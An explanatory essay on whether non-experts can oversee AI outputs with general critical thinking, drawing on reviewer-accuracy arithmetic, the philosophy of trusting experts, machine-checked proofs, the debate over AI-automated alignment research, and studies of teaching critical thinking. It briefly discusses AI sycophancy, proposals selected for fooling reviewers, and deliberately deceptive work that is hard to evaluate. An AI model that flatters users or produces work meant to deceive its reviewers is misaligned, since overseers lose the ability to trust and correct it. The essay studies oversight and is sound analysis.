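# Can Non-Experts Oversee AI Outputs Using General Critical Thinking Alone?

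## What it means to oversee AI work without knowing the subject

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what an AI system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. The person doing this often knows less about the subject than the system does. AI models draft contracts, write software and summarise medical research for people who could not have done the work themselves, and someone must still decide whether to use the result. Many plans for managing AI rely on the assumption that good general judgement is enough for that decision. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have examined parts of this assumption and disagree about it. Oversight is also becoming a legal duty in the European Union, where the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act already applies in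 part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

Suppose a manager with no legal training works at a small firm that hires out forklift trucks. An AI model has drafted the clause that limits what the firm must pay if a truck fails on a customer's site. The clause is half a page of fluent legal English, and the manager must approve it, change it or pay a lawyer to look at it.

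### The terms

Researchers often use "oversight" broadly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses it to cover the monitoring, guidance and control of AI systems. The manager's task is narrower, so here the word means judging an AI output well enough to accept, correct or reject it for good reason. A manager who signs every clause unread will be right whenever the model is right, but that isn't oversight, because the manager has no good reason for accepting the output.

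A non-expert is a person without training in the subject of the output, however able or well educated they are otherwise. A heart surgeon is a non-expert on the forklift clause. The surgeon and the manager both lack domain knowledge, meaning the facts, methods and learned patterns of one subject. A contract lawyer's domain knowledge includes the relevant statutes and a feel for what such clauses normally contain.

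General critical thinking consists of habits and rules of reasoning meant for use in any subject, such as looking for counter-evidence, contradictions and conflicts of interest. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), the cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham offers a working definition in which thinking is critical if it is novel, self-directed and effective. Thinking is novel if it does more than recall the answer to an earlier case, and self-directed if it does more than carry out someone else's instructions. It is effective if it respects conventions that make good conclusions more likely, such as considering both sides and offering evidence for claims.

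Willingham adds that what counts as effective thinking varies by subject. If the conventions of good thinking differ between law and medicine, "critical thinking" may be a large collection of specific skills rather than a single ability. Willingham reads the existing data as favouring the view that it is a collection, but calls the matter uncertain. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, also treat critical thinking as sensitive to its subject. They define a version specific to AI because traditional critical thinking examines stated arguments and evidence, whereas the process behind an AI answer is largely hidden from the user. A reader of AI text therefore has to check sources and facts as well as reasoning.

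### Errors that show and errors that do not

Suppose the first sentence of the forklift clause limits the firm's liability to twelve months of hire fees, and the last sentence limits it to six. This is a visible error, meaning one that shows in the output itself. The manager can find it without knowing any law, by patiently comparing one part of the text with another. An unsupported step in an argument is also a visible error.

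Now suppose the clause also frees the firm from paying for injuries its carelessness causes, but such a term has no effect under the law governing the contract. The sentence is clear, fits the rest of the page, and looks well drafted because it favours the firm. The manager will sign it and believe the firm has a protection that it lacks. This is a knowledge-dependent error, which only someone who knows the subject or finds the right source can recognise.

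Under the second half of that definition, a non-expert could still find the problem. A search for the rules on excluding liability for injury might reveal it in minutes, but the manager would first have to suspect that this sentence, out of twenty, needed checking.

A reviewer who does not know the subject can also object to sound work. The clause might state a general limit on liability and, two lines later, list losses to which the limit does not apply. The manager could mistake this for another contradiction, while a lawyer would recognise a rule followed by its exceptions. Any fair measure of oversight has to count these mistaken objections as well as the bad work that reviewers pass.

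### Three positions

One view is that general reasoning is enough for most of what matters. Bad answers often contain steps that do not follow, or cite sources that do not support them, and a careful outsider can check for both. Willingham, who doubts that anyone has a proven way to teach general thinking skills directly, still grants that some rules hold in every field: a straw-man argument is always weak, and a conflict of interest is always a reason for suspicion. Lau and colleagues offer some evidence specific to AI. They built a 13-item questionnaire measuring how much people verify AI output, try to understand how the models work, and reflect on their reliance on them. People who scored higher were better at telling true from false in a fact-checking task that used ChatGPT. This is a correlation, though, and the high scorers may also have known more about the topics.

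People who think subject knowledge is necessary can accept all the general rules but deny that a non-expert can apply them. In Willingham's example from science, a control group should match the treated group in everything except the treatment. Anyone can learn that rule, but no two groups match in everything, so the experimenter has to choose which traits to equalise, and choosing well requires knowing which traits affect the result. Likewise, the advice to "check whether the clause leaves out anything important" is sound, but the manager needs a lawyer's sense of what ought to be there to follow it. Evidence on transfer, which means applying a skill learned on one kind of problem to another, is also relevant to this view.

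Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. Researchers in this field assume the reviewer doesn't know the subject and change the reviewer's task. A designer might split a hard question into easier ones, or have a second AI argue against the first while the person judges between them. Xu and colleagues describe the aim as building systems in which less capable humans can meaningfully supervise more capable AI. They add that empirical tests of these designs remain limited.

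Even a simple change of procedure can help. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested having a person and an AI answer separately, with a second person breaking any tie. Across ten datasets, this beat the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. But it requires people who are fairly good at the original problem. On fake hotel reviews, which unaided people identified barely better than chance, it did worse in some comparisons than showing people the AI's advice with an explanation. A better procedure can help reviewers use what they know, but these results don't show that it can replace knowledge they lack.

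### When review beats acceptance

If an experiment reports only how accurate reviewers were, readers can't tell much about whether the reviewers helped. When a model is right 95% of the time, a manager who approves everything unread is also right 95% of the time. This figure is the deference baseline, the accuracy a reviewer would reach by accepting every answer the model gives. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, applied the same test to clinical psychology, asking whether a diagnostic instrument produces more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They found that the literature almost never reported base rates, which made it hard or impossible to tell.

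Three quantities settle whether a reviewer beats the baseline. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Let d be the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and f the false alarm rate, the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. On a question with two options, overturning a wrong answer always yields the right one. Accuracy after review is then the right answers left alone plus the wrong answers put right:

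p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

Subtracting p leaves (1 − p)d − pf, the gain from corrections minus the loss from false alarms. Review improves on acceptance only if this is positive, which is to say only if

d/f > p/(1 − p)

In medicine, the left-hand side is called the positive likelihood ratio, which *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* gives as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. The right-hand side is the odds that the model is right, which rise steeply as models improve. The reviewer's ratio must exceed 3 when p = 0.75, 19 when p = 0.95, and 99 when p = 0.99.

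A hypothetical reviewer corrects 60% of wrong answers and overturns 10% of right ones, a ratio of 6. The table shows the results when this reviewer checks 1,000 answers from each of three models.

| Model's accuracy (p) | Right before review | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Right after review | Highest false alarm rate that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 750 | 150 | 75 | 825 | 20% |
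| 0.95 | 950 | 30 | 95 | 885 | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 990 | 6 | 99 | 897 | 0.6% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, but the review produces 75 more right answers with the weakest model and 93 fewer with the strongest.

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) reports a real case in which AI models were the reviewers. A model had answered 786 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, so a review would raise the score only if the share of errors it corrected was more than about 3.7 times the share of right answers it spoiled. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but spoiled 122 right answers, a ratio just under 3, which left 762 right. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and spoiled 66, a ratio of about 5.2, which left 813 right. Working alone, each reviewer had answered 803 of the questions correctly. Haiku therefore knew more of the answers than the model it was checking but still made the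 work worse, which suggests that knowing the subject and reviewing well are separate abilities, at least in AI models.

Counting how often reviewers object cannot replace measuring the two rates. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who override it one time in three. Their joint accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong answers, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

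A high rate of error detection can mislead in the same way. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), AI models that reviewed their own answers detected more errors than any other arrangement but did not significantly improve accuracy, because they also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right. The model revising the work limited the damage by ignoring most of the mistaken rejections and returning the same correct answer. The catch rate here therefore counts corrections. Outside two-option questions, noticing an error does not supply the right answer, just as noticing that two liability limits conflict would not tell the manager which one is correct.

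Two biases affect these rates. Automation bias, which *Automation bias in the AI Act* defines as the human tendency to over-rely on AI outputs, lowers the catch rate. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and favor evidence that fits what one already believes. It can cause errors in either direction, since a manager who trusts the model may overlook the conflicting limits and one who distrusts it may find fault with sound drafting. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

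Better models may also make reviewers worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so as models make fewer errors, the catch rate could fall just as the required ratio rises. A theoretical analysis, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), finds that if people fail to allow for the overlap between their knowledge and the AI's, then beyond some level of capability the AI does better alone than with their help. An ideal reasoner, by contrast, always adds something and overrides the AI only when the evidence warrants it. The break-even condition quantifies the harm of overriding too readily.

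### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far a missed error and a false alarm have counted equally, as they do in a quiz. In the forklift firm they do not. A false alarm costs an hour of a lawyer's time to confirm that the clause was fine. A missed error could leave the firm paying for an injury. If a missed error costs k times as much as a false alarm, each correction is worth k times as much, and review pays when

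d/f > p/(k(1 − p))

With p = 0.95 and k = 10, the required ratio drops from 19 to 1.9. The reviewer in the table has a ratio of 6, which is well above that, even though using this reviewer lowers the number of right answers. With p = 0.99, the same reviewer is worth having once a missed error is about 17 times as bad as a false alarm.

How suspicious a reviewer should be also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with breast-cancer screening. A stricter cut-off finds 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm in 20% of healthy women, while a more lenient one finds 95% and raises a false alarm in 50%, so the ratio of the two rates falls from 4 to 1.9. The paper shows that the best cut-off depends on the prior odds multiplied by a ratio of harms and benefits. If missing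 an error and objecting wrongly are equally harmful, and p = 0.95, a reviewer should object to an AI answer only when the signs of trouble are at least 19 times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. This threshold applies to a single answer, whereas d/f is an average over all the answers the reviewer objects to.

If the stakes are high enough, a non-expert's review has to beat sending every clause to the lawyer, rather than signing every clause unread. If the model is right with probability p, sending every clause is cheaper than signing every clause once a missed error costs more than p/(1 − p) times as much as a false alarm. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the threshold is 19 times, and one serious forklift injury could easily cost the firm more than 19 hours of legal fees.

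## Arguments about whether a layperson can judge an expert's work

A manager who cannot judge the forklift clause can pay a lawyer to review it, but the manager cannot judge the lawyer's opinion of it either. Philosophers call this the novice-expert problem. Plato raised it in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Two modern papers, one by John Hardwig and one by Alvin Goldman, set out the main positions. Both papers are about human experts, and some of their reasoning applies differently when the expert is an AI model.

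### Relying on reasons one cannot assess

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) admits that he believes many things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having evidence for them himself. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a claim, and a layperson, B, has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig argues that B's belief is then rational, even if B could not do, assess or understand A's research. B's reasons are evidence that A has done the work needed to know, not evidence for the claim itself. Hardwig's main argument is that the alternative is absurd. People in a complex society together know far more than any one of them could check, so if deference were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

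Experts also defer to each other, even within their own fields. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data took perhaps another 50, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

Hardwig's argument suggests that critical thinking alone is not enough to oversee experts. A layperson can raise an objection that may even be devastating, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is. Hardwig says that if he suspected his doctor of incompetence, he would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. Asking the right questions exposes only the more obvious quacks. Asking other doctors helps, but the patient then relies on several experts instead of one. He thinks patients should not diagnose themselves even after reading up on an illness.

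As an exception, he allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments directly.

On Hardwig's account, the manager could reasonably accept an AI-drafted clause without understanding it, if there were good grounds for thinking the model reliable on such clauses. The account is much less useful for correcting or rejecting a clause.

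### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects to Hardwig's description of lay trust as "blind", arguing that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think one expert's case is better than another's. Goldman considers a novice who has no time to become an expert and faces two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

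This list is hard to apply to an AI model because a company can run many copies of it, and all of them share the same errors. For example, if the manager opens a new session with the model that drafted the clause and asks it to review the draft, the review comes from a copy with the same errors as the one that wrote it.

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can find out whether it is true, and esoteric if not. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric, but a novice can still watch how two experts argue. If one rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge, relies partly on this inference. Goldman also treats quick, smooth replies as a sign of mastery, but a weak one, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. The sign is even weaker with AI models, because they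 write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

**Agreement.** Most people would feel safer if ten experts approved the clause than if one did. Goldman shows when they should. Let H be the hypothesis that the clause is valid, X the first reviewer's approval and Y the second's. The two approvals together multiply the odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

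Suppose a model approves 90% of valid clauses and 30% of invalid ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a clause is valid by 3, so a manager who began at even odds should now be 75% confident. Approval from a second reviewer with the same rates but independent errors would raise that to 90%. But if later sessions of the model approve whatever the first approved, their approvals add no evidence, and confidence stays at 75% however many sessions the manager opens.

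Two sessions with the same model sometimes disagree, but their agreement is evidence that an answer is correct only if the second session is less likely to repeat the first's mistaken approvals than its correct ones. If it repeated 95% of the correct approvals and 80% of the mistaken ones, confidence would rise only from 75% to 78%. Agreement between models from different companies should be stronger evidence, although those models learn from much of the same text. Goldman similarly points out that two specialists in one field have often learned from the same third person.

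In *When experts disagree*, Coady grants that counting experts is often a bad idea, but replies that dependent opinions are not always worthless. For example, a person's careful choice of a guru is some evidence in the guru's favour. Copies of a model never chose to agree with each other, so this defence does not apply to them.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Because copies of an AI model are alike, lawyers can test one copy on liability clauses and apply the result to all of them, whereas two graduates of the same law school may differ greatly. The manager still has to find out whether the test included clauses like this one and whether the company has changed the model since.

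**Interests and biases.** A novice can often find out who is paying an expert. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. But he warns that a bias shared by a whole field is hard for outsiders to see. AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, a bias that researchers call sycophancy. Comparing answers from copies of the same model will not reveal this bias because every copy has it. The manager could ask twice whether the clause is enforceable, presenting it once as the firm's draft and once as the customer's. If the answer changes, the manager has found a bias without knowing any law.

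Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, anyone can tell whether a repaired air conditioner works. Jurors can't collect such records for expert witnesses, but AI models answer so many questions that their records could be very long, and one copy's record counts for the others. But many answers never become easy to check. A flaw in the forklift clause, for example, might go unnoticed for years and appear only after an injury and a lawsuit.

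Credentials and track records also indicate only how often the model is right (p in the break-even condition). They don't identify which answers are wrong, which is what the manager is trying to find out.

Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It agrees with him that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute directly, but also doubts that assessing the experts leads reliably to better-justified judgements.

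### Interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described interactional expertise, a level between layperson and specialist. People who have it speak a field's language well enough to discuss it with specialists and question them, but could not do the specialists' work. Collins, the best-known example, spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves but did not become a physicist himself. In a later test, physicists from the field read answers that Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist had given to technical questions, and most could not tell which were his. Collins and Evans also discuss the AIDS activists in San Francisco who learned enough medical science to argue with researchers about the design of drug trials.

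If they are right, a reviewer needs more than general reasoning but doesn't need to be able to produce the work. Someone who had negotiated hire contracts alongside lawyers for ten years might be unable to draft the forklift clause, but would know to ask whether a court would enforce the part about injuries.

Collins and Evans think interactional expertise comes from long immersion in conversation with specialists. They distinguish it from what an outsider can learn by reading technical papers, which do not show on their own which results specialists take seriously. It is also specific to one field, so Collins's fluency in gravitational waves would not help the forklift firm. Goldman has a similar category, the expert in a "weak" sense, who knows a field's evidence and the opinions of its leading researchers but may be wrong about its main questions. *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople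 Identify Them?* counts this as expertise on a narrower subject, the field's literature. By the same reasoning, interactional expertise is a kind of domain knowledge, though it takes less effort to acquire than full training.

A manager who learned contract law by talking to the AI model that wrote a clause would probably learn the model's mistakes as well.

### Is checking easier than doing?

The best general argument for non-expert oversight is that people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), by Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, collects examples. Football fans can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists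 believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

The argument is strongest for tasks like factorisation, where an answer is much easier to check than to find. Suppose an AI model gives 83 × 97 as the factorisation of 8,051. Finding these factors by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, and for numbers hundreds of digits long the search can be impractical. Checking them takes one multiplication. 83 × 100 is 8,300, and subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8,051. Anyone who can multiply can do this, and it doesn't matter whether the model is honest or how it found the factors.

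Now suppose the model's answer also includes the claim that 8,051 has no factor between 1 and 83. Multiplying 83 by 97 doesn't confirm this claim, which is harder to check because the checker has to rule out every smaller factor. A patient checker could do this by dividing 8,051 by each of the 22 primes below 83. A checker who knows that each number has only one prime factorisation needs just eight divisions, to show that neither 83 nor 97 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

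A diagnosis involves a claim of this second kind. Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain that spreads to the back, and an AI model diagnoses a heart attack and recommends a drug that dissolves blood clots. The model does not mention aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. A dissection can cause the same pain, and the drug could make it fatal. The answer contains no contradiction, and a search for the symptoms of a heart attack would support every line of it.

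A careful layperson might ask what else could cause the pain, and a search would probably turn up dissection among many other conditions. The layperson would then have to decide which ones fit this patient and which tests would rule them out. A doctor would go through the same possibilities whether making the diagnosis or checking it, so in this case checking requires the same knowledge and saves little work.

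Leike himself gives two exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Shoppers cannot judge food supplements without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor ones.

In most of these comparisons, "easier" means that a given person can check a piece of work faster than they could produce it. Non-expert oversight requires that a person who lacks the producer's knowledge can check the work at all. Both are true of multiplication because nearly everyone knows arithmetic.

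### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Computers can now do much of the checking in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. He made the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is 17 million lines long. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

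One day later, the developers and users of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria: the formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

Computers did the last three checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib, and several proof checkers accepted the result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein published the scripts for it so that anyone could repeat it. A layperson with enough computing power could run the scripts and would have as much reason as a mathematician to trust the result.

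That trust depends on the checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that the number of bugs people found in Lean's core checker and in others spiked earlier that year. Lean's developers recommend using several checkers by different programmers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the rest. Goldman's argument requires this kind of independence, which copies of one AI model lack.

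Checking the first criterion still requires mathematicians. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Suppose someone mistakenly formalised it as a statement only about zeros with real part greater than 1. The function has no such zeros, so the statement would have no counterexamples, and a checker would rightly accept a proof of it. That proof would show nothing about the Riemann hypothesis. Only someone who understands both the mathematics and the notation would notice the mistake.

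Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, and experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted the version in Mathlib. Little of the proof needs this kind of vetting. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain everything Alpöge claims to have proved.

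With the machine, the expert therefore only has to read a short statement instead of following the whole argument. This works because mathematicians could state exactly what they wanted proved. Nobody has a formal statement of "this clause protects the firm" for a computer to check, and writing one would require a lawyer.

### The dispute over AI alignment research

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many AI companies plan to have AI do much of this research, which raises the question of who could judge the results.

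Leike argues that people can evaluate this research more easily than they can produce it. As evidence he cites peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers are also machine-learning researchers themselves, so the example shows that experts can check a paper faster than they can write one, but not whether outsiders can judge it.

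John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues instead in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that the client's ignorance is the main obstacle to handing over intellectual work. He opens with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Such a client cannot tell experts from charlatans and misunderstands what a real expert says. Worst of all, the client may not notice that the project has failed, and so has no reason to try again. Wentworth argues that better software for the client would help only if its designer already knew which mistakes to prevent.

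Leike's best reply is that if people could not recognise a good solution without being able to find it themselves, research by humans would fail too. Someone who solved alignment could never convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it alone. A review posted under Wentworth's essay adds that no marketplace of ideas would work in such a world, whereas people constantly understand ideas they could not have invented.

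Wentworth's best answer is his advice that the client learn more about the subject. He thinks even incomplete knowledge makes a client more likely to notice an error. On this view, researchers can convince one another because each has learned enough to follow the argument, and a client who has not done so cannot join in. This is close to the case for interactional expertise.

A commenter on Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objects that choosing the research that looks best to reviewers also favours research that fools them. Suppose an AI model produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound, and a reviewer approves 90% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones. The reviewer approves 9 sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Leike accepts that developers can over-optimise any measure of quality, but expects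 some measures to stay useful for a while. He also concedes that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. If reviewers could not safely run a suspicious program, rewriting it might be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the problem by type of research in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). Some work aims to improve a score, and anyone can see whether the score went up. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging because they can test predictions. Conceptual research, such as deciding whether an untested safety plan would work, can't be checked in either way. People can only think and argue about it, and in similar fields, such as philosophy, they keep disagreeing. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string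 theory, even if they split the job into small parts and heard AI systems debate it.

Leike's principle looks sound for experiments, and Wentworth's worry is most serious for conceptual work. In reply to the pessimists, Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. He adds that the AI need only match the best human researchers, whose work people already judge. A pessimist can answer that people judge a colleague's work partly by knowing that the colleague is trying to get it right. Carlsmith agrees that evidence of this may be harder to get for an AI.

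Later results fit his division. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for faults such as deception, and Anthropic's full report found that Claude's best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. That work had benchmark scores to measure success, but in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike says that his team spent much of 2025 on supervising AI in hard tasks without clear measures of success, and made little progress. He still expects people to be able to follow a human-level AI researcher's work, because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all".

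A reader's comment under that post returns to the problem of copies, arguing that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models could all make the same subtle mistake across a field. One answer is that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time and can adjust for shared errors once they notice them, but the reviewers would have to know the field to notice them.

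## Trials of teaching critical thinking and whether it carries over to new subjects

Looking for contradictions, missing evidence and conflicts of interest helps a reviewer in an unfamiliar field only if people who learn these habits on one kind of problem also use them on others. Psychologists have been testing for this transfer since 1901.

Transfer is near when the old and new problems are alike and far when they are not. A manager who learns to find conflicting terms in forklift contracts and then finds them in an office lease shows near transfer. Finding a similar flaw in a drug trial summary would be far transfer. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, point out that distance also depends on the time since the training, the place and the purpose of the task. Checking an AI-drafted contract at work in autumn is far from taking a classroom course in spring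 in all three ways.

### Latin and the trained mind

Nineteenth-century educators defended Latin and geometry because they believed that subjects demanding logical thought would make pupils logical in everything else. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike doubted this, and in 1901 he and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. Much of their improvement disappeared when they were given other shapes and sizes. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements.

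He later tested the claim about Latin on more than 8,000 high-school pupils. They took tests of general ability a school year apart, and Thorndike compared the gains of pupils whose timetables differed by one subject. One pupil might take English, history, geometry and Latin, and another might take shop work instead of Latin. Willingham recounts in American Educator that the Latin pupils didn't gain more than the others, as they should have if Latin trained the mind. Pupils' ability at the start predicted their gains far better than their subjects did. Thorndike thought Latin had its reputation because able pupils chose it.

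The pupils picked their own courses and a year is a short time, so the study could have missed a small effect, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as schools had claimed. People can easily make the same mistake about critical thinking, crediting a course with skills its students already had. If philosophy graduates are good at spotting bad arguments, that may be because people with that skill choose to study philosophy.

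Educators have since tried other subjects. According to Willingham, music lessons and chess have not raised general intelligence as people hoped. But a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that learning to program modestly improved mathematics, reasoning and spatial skills, though not literacy. Willingham attributes these gains to overlap between programming and the skills that improved, an explanation close to Thorndike's theory of shared elements.

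### A solution people held but did not use

Thorndike's results don't show why transfer fails. People might not have learned the general idea, or they might have learned it but not seen that it applied. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) separated these possibilities with a medical puzzle. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays would harm neither. How can the doctor use the rays to save the patient?

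The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet. Of 50 students who tried the puzzle without help, 8% thought of this. Other students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined so that a small group can pass and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. When the instructions mentioned that the story might contain a hint, 76% of its readers found the converging rays, or at least the idea of using several directions.

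Similarity between the problems mattered even with the hint. In another version of the story, the general divides the army in the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see. Only 49% of those who read this version solved the tumour puzzle. In a further experiment, students had to work out the general's plan themselves. Of the 45 students, 22 thought of dividing the army, but only nine of those 22 found the matching treatment, although the instructions encouraged them to use the first problem.

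Far fewer people used the fortress story without the hint, even when they had just read it. A textbook account, Macmillan's *Problem Solving*, puts the success rate at 30% for people who read one such story and 75% for those who also received a hint or read more than one. Bauernschmidt later repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that the hint made people significantly more likely to solve the puzzle.

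Most people, then, could use the idea once they were told to, but had trouble noticing that it was relevant. A manager reading an AI-drafted contract is usually like the students who got no hint, since nothing on the page indicates which rule of good reasoning applies.

Teachers can make students more likely to notice that a new problem has the same structure as one they have seen before. Willingham describes an experiment in which business students read two stories, one about companies with a shipping problem and one about friends planning a holiday. The same type of contract settled both negotiations. Two weeks later, students who had compared the stories were more likely to use that contract on a new problem than students who had only read them. After long practice with the same kind of problem in many settings, people also stop being distracted by whether it is about cars or savings bonds.

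### What happened when schools taught critical thinking

Philip Abrami and colleagues' *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (2015) pooled studies of courses that set out to teach critical thinking itself, rather than indirectly through Latin or fortress stories. It started with 867 results from studies going back to the 1930s and dropped those with weak designs or unstandardised tests, which left 341. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a short review for teachers, reports the findings.

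They measured each result as an effect size, g, which is the difference between the average scores of the taught and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The average effect size was 0.30. If scores follow a bell curve, teaching with this effect moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd among untaught students. Clearing House Unterricht estimates that a randomly chosen taught student will score higher than a randomly chosen untaught student about 60% of the time.

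Effects varied widely around the average. In 80 of the 341 results, students taught critical thinking did worse than the comparison group, and Abrami and colleagues could not explain why.

They also compared four ways of teaching, using categories from the philosopher Robert Ennis. The percentiles in the table follow from the effect sizes.

| Type of teaching | What students get | Average g | Number of results | Average student moves to |
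|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | General principles, with no set subject | 0.26 | 44 | 60th percentile |
| Infused | A subject, with the principles pointed out | 0.29 | 152 | 61st percentile |
| Immersed | A thought-provoking subject course, with the principles left unstated | 0.23 | 61 | 59th percentile |
| Mixed | A separate strand on general principles alongside subject teaching | 0.38 | 84 | 65th percentile |

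The differences between the four types of teaching were not statistically significant, so mixed teaching may not be the best. But generic courses did raise scores, which counts against the view that they teach nothing.

The figure for adults matters most for AI oversight, but it is also one of the least certain. The average gain for graduate students and adult learners was 0.21, based on only 17 results. Abrami and colleagues describe this as the only age group whose gain they could not distinguish from zero, although Clearing House Unterricht's table marks it as significant.

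More recent reviews have mostly raised doubts about the quality of the evidence. Schoute and Alexander (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*, examined 45 studies of undergraduates published since 2010. Thirty-seven reported some benefit, but only four assigned students to groups at random, and more than half relied entirely on students' self-reports. Measures of how students saw their own thinking or attitudes showed a benefit 80% of the time, compared with 65% for tests of the skill itself. Students' opinions of their own critical thinking may therefore have improved faster than their ability.

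### What a better test score leaves open

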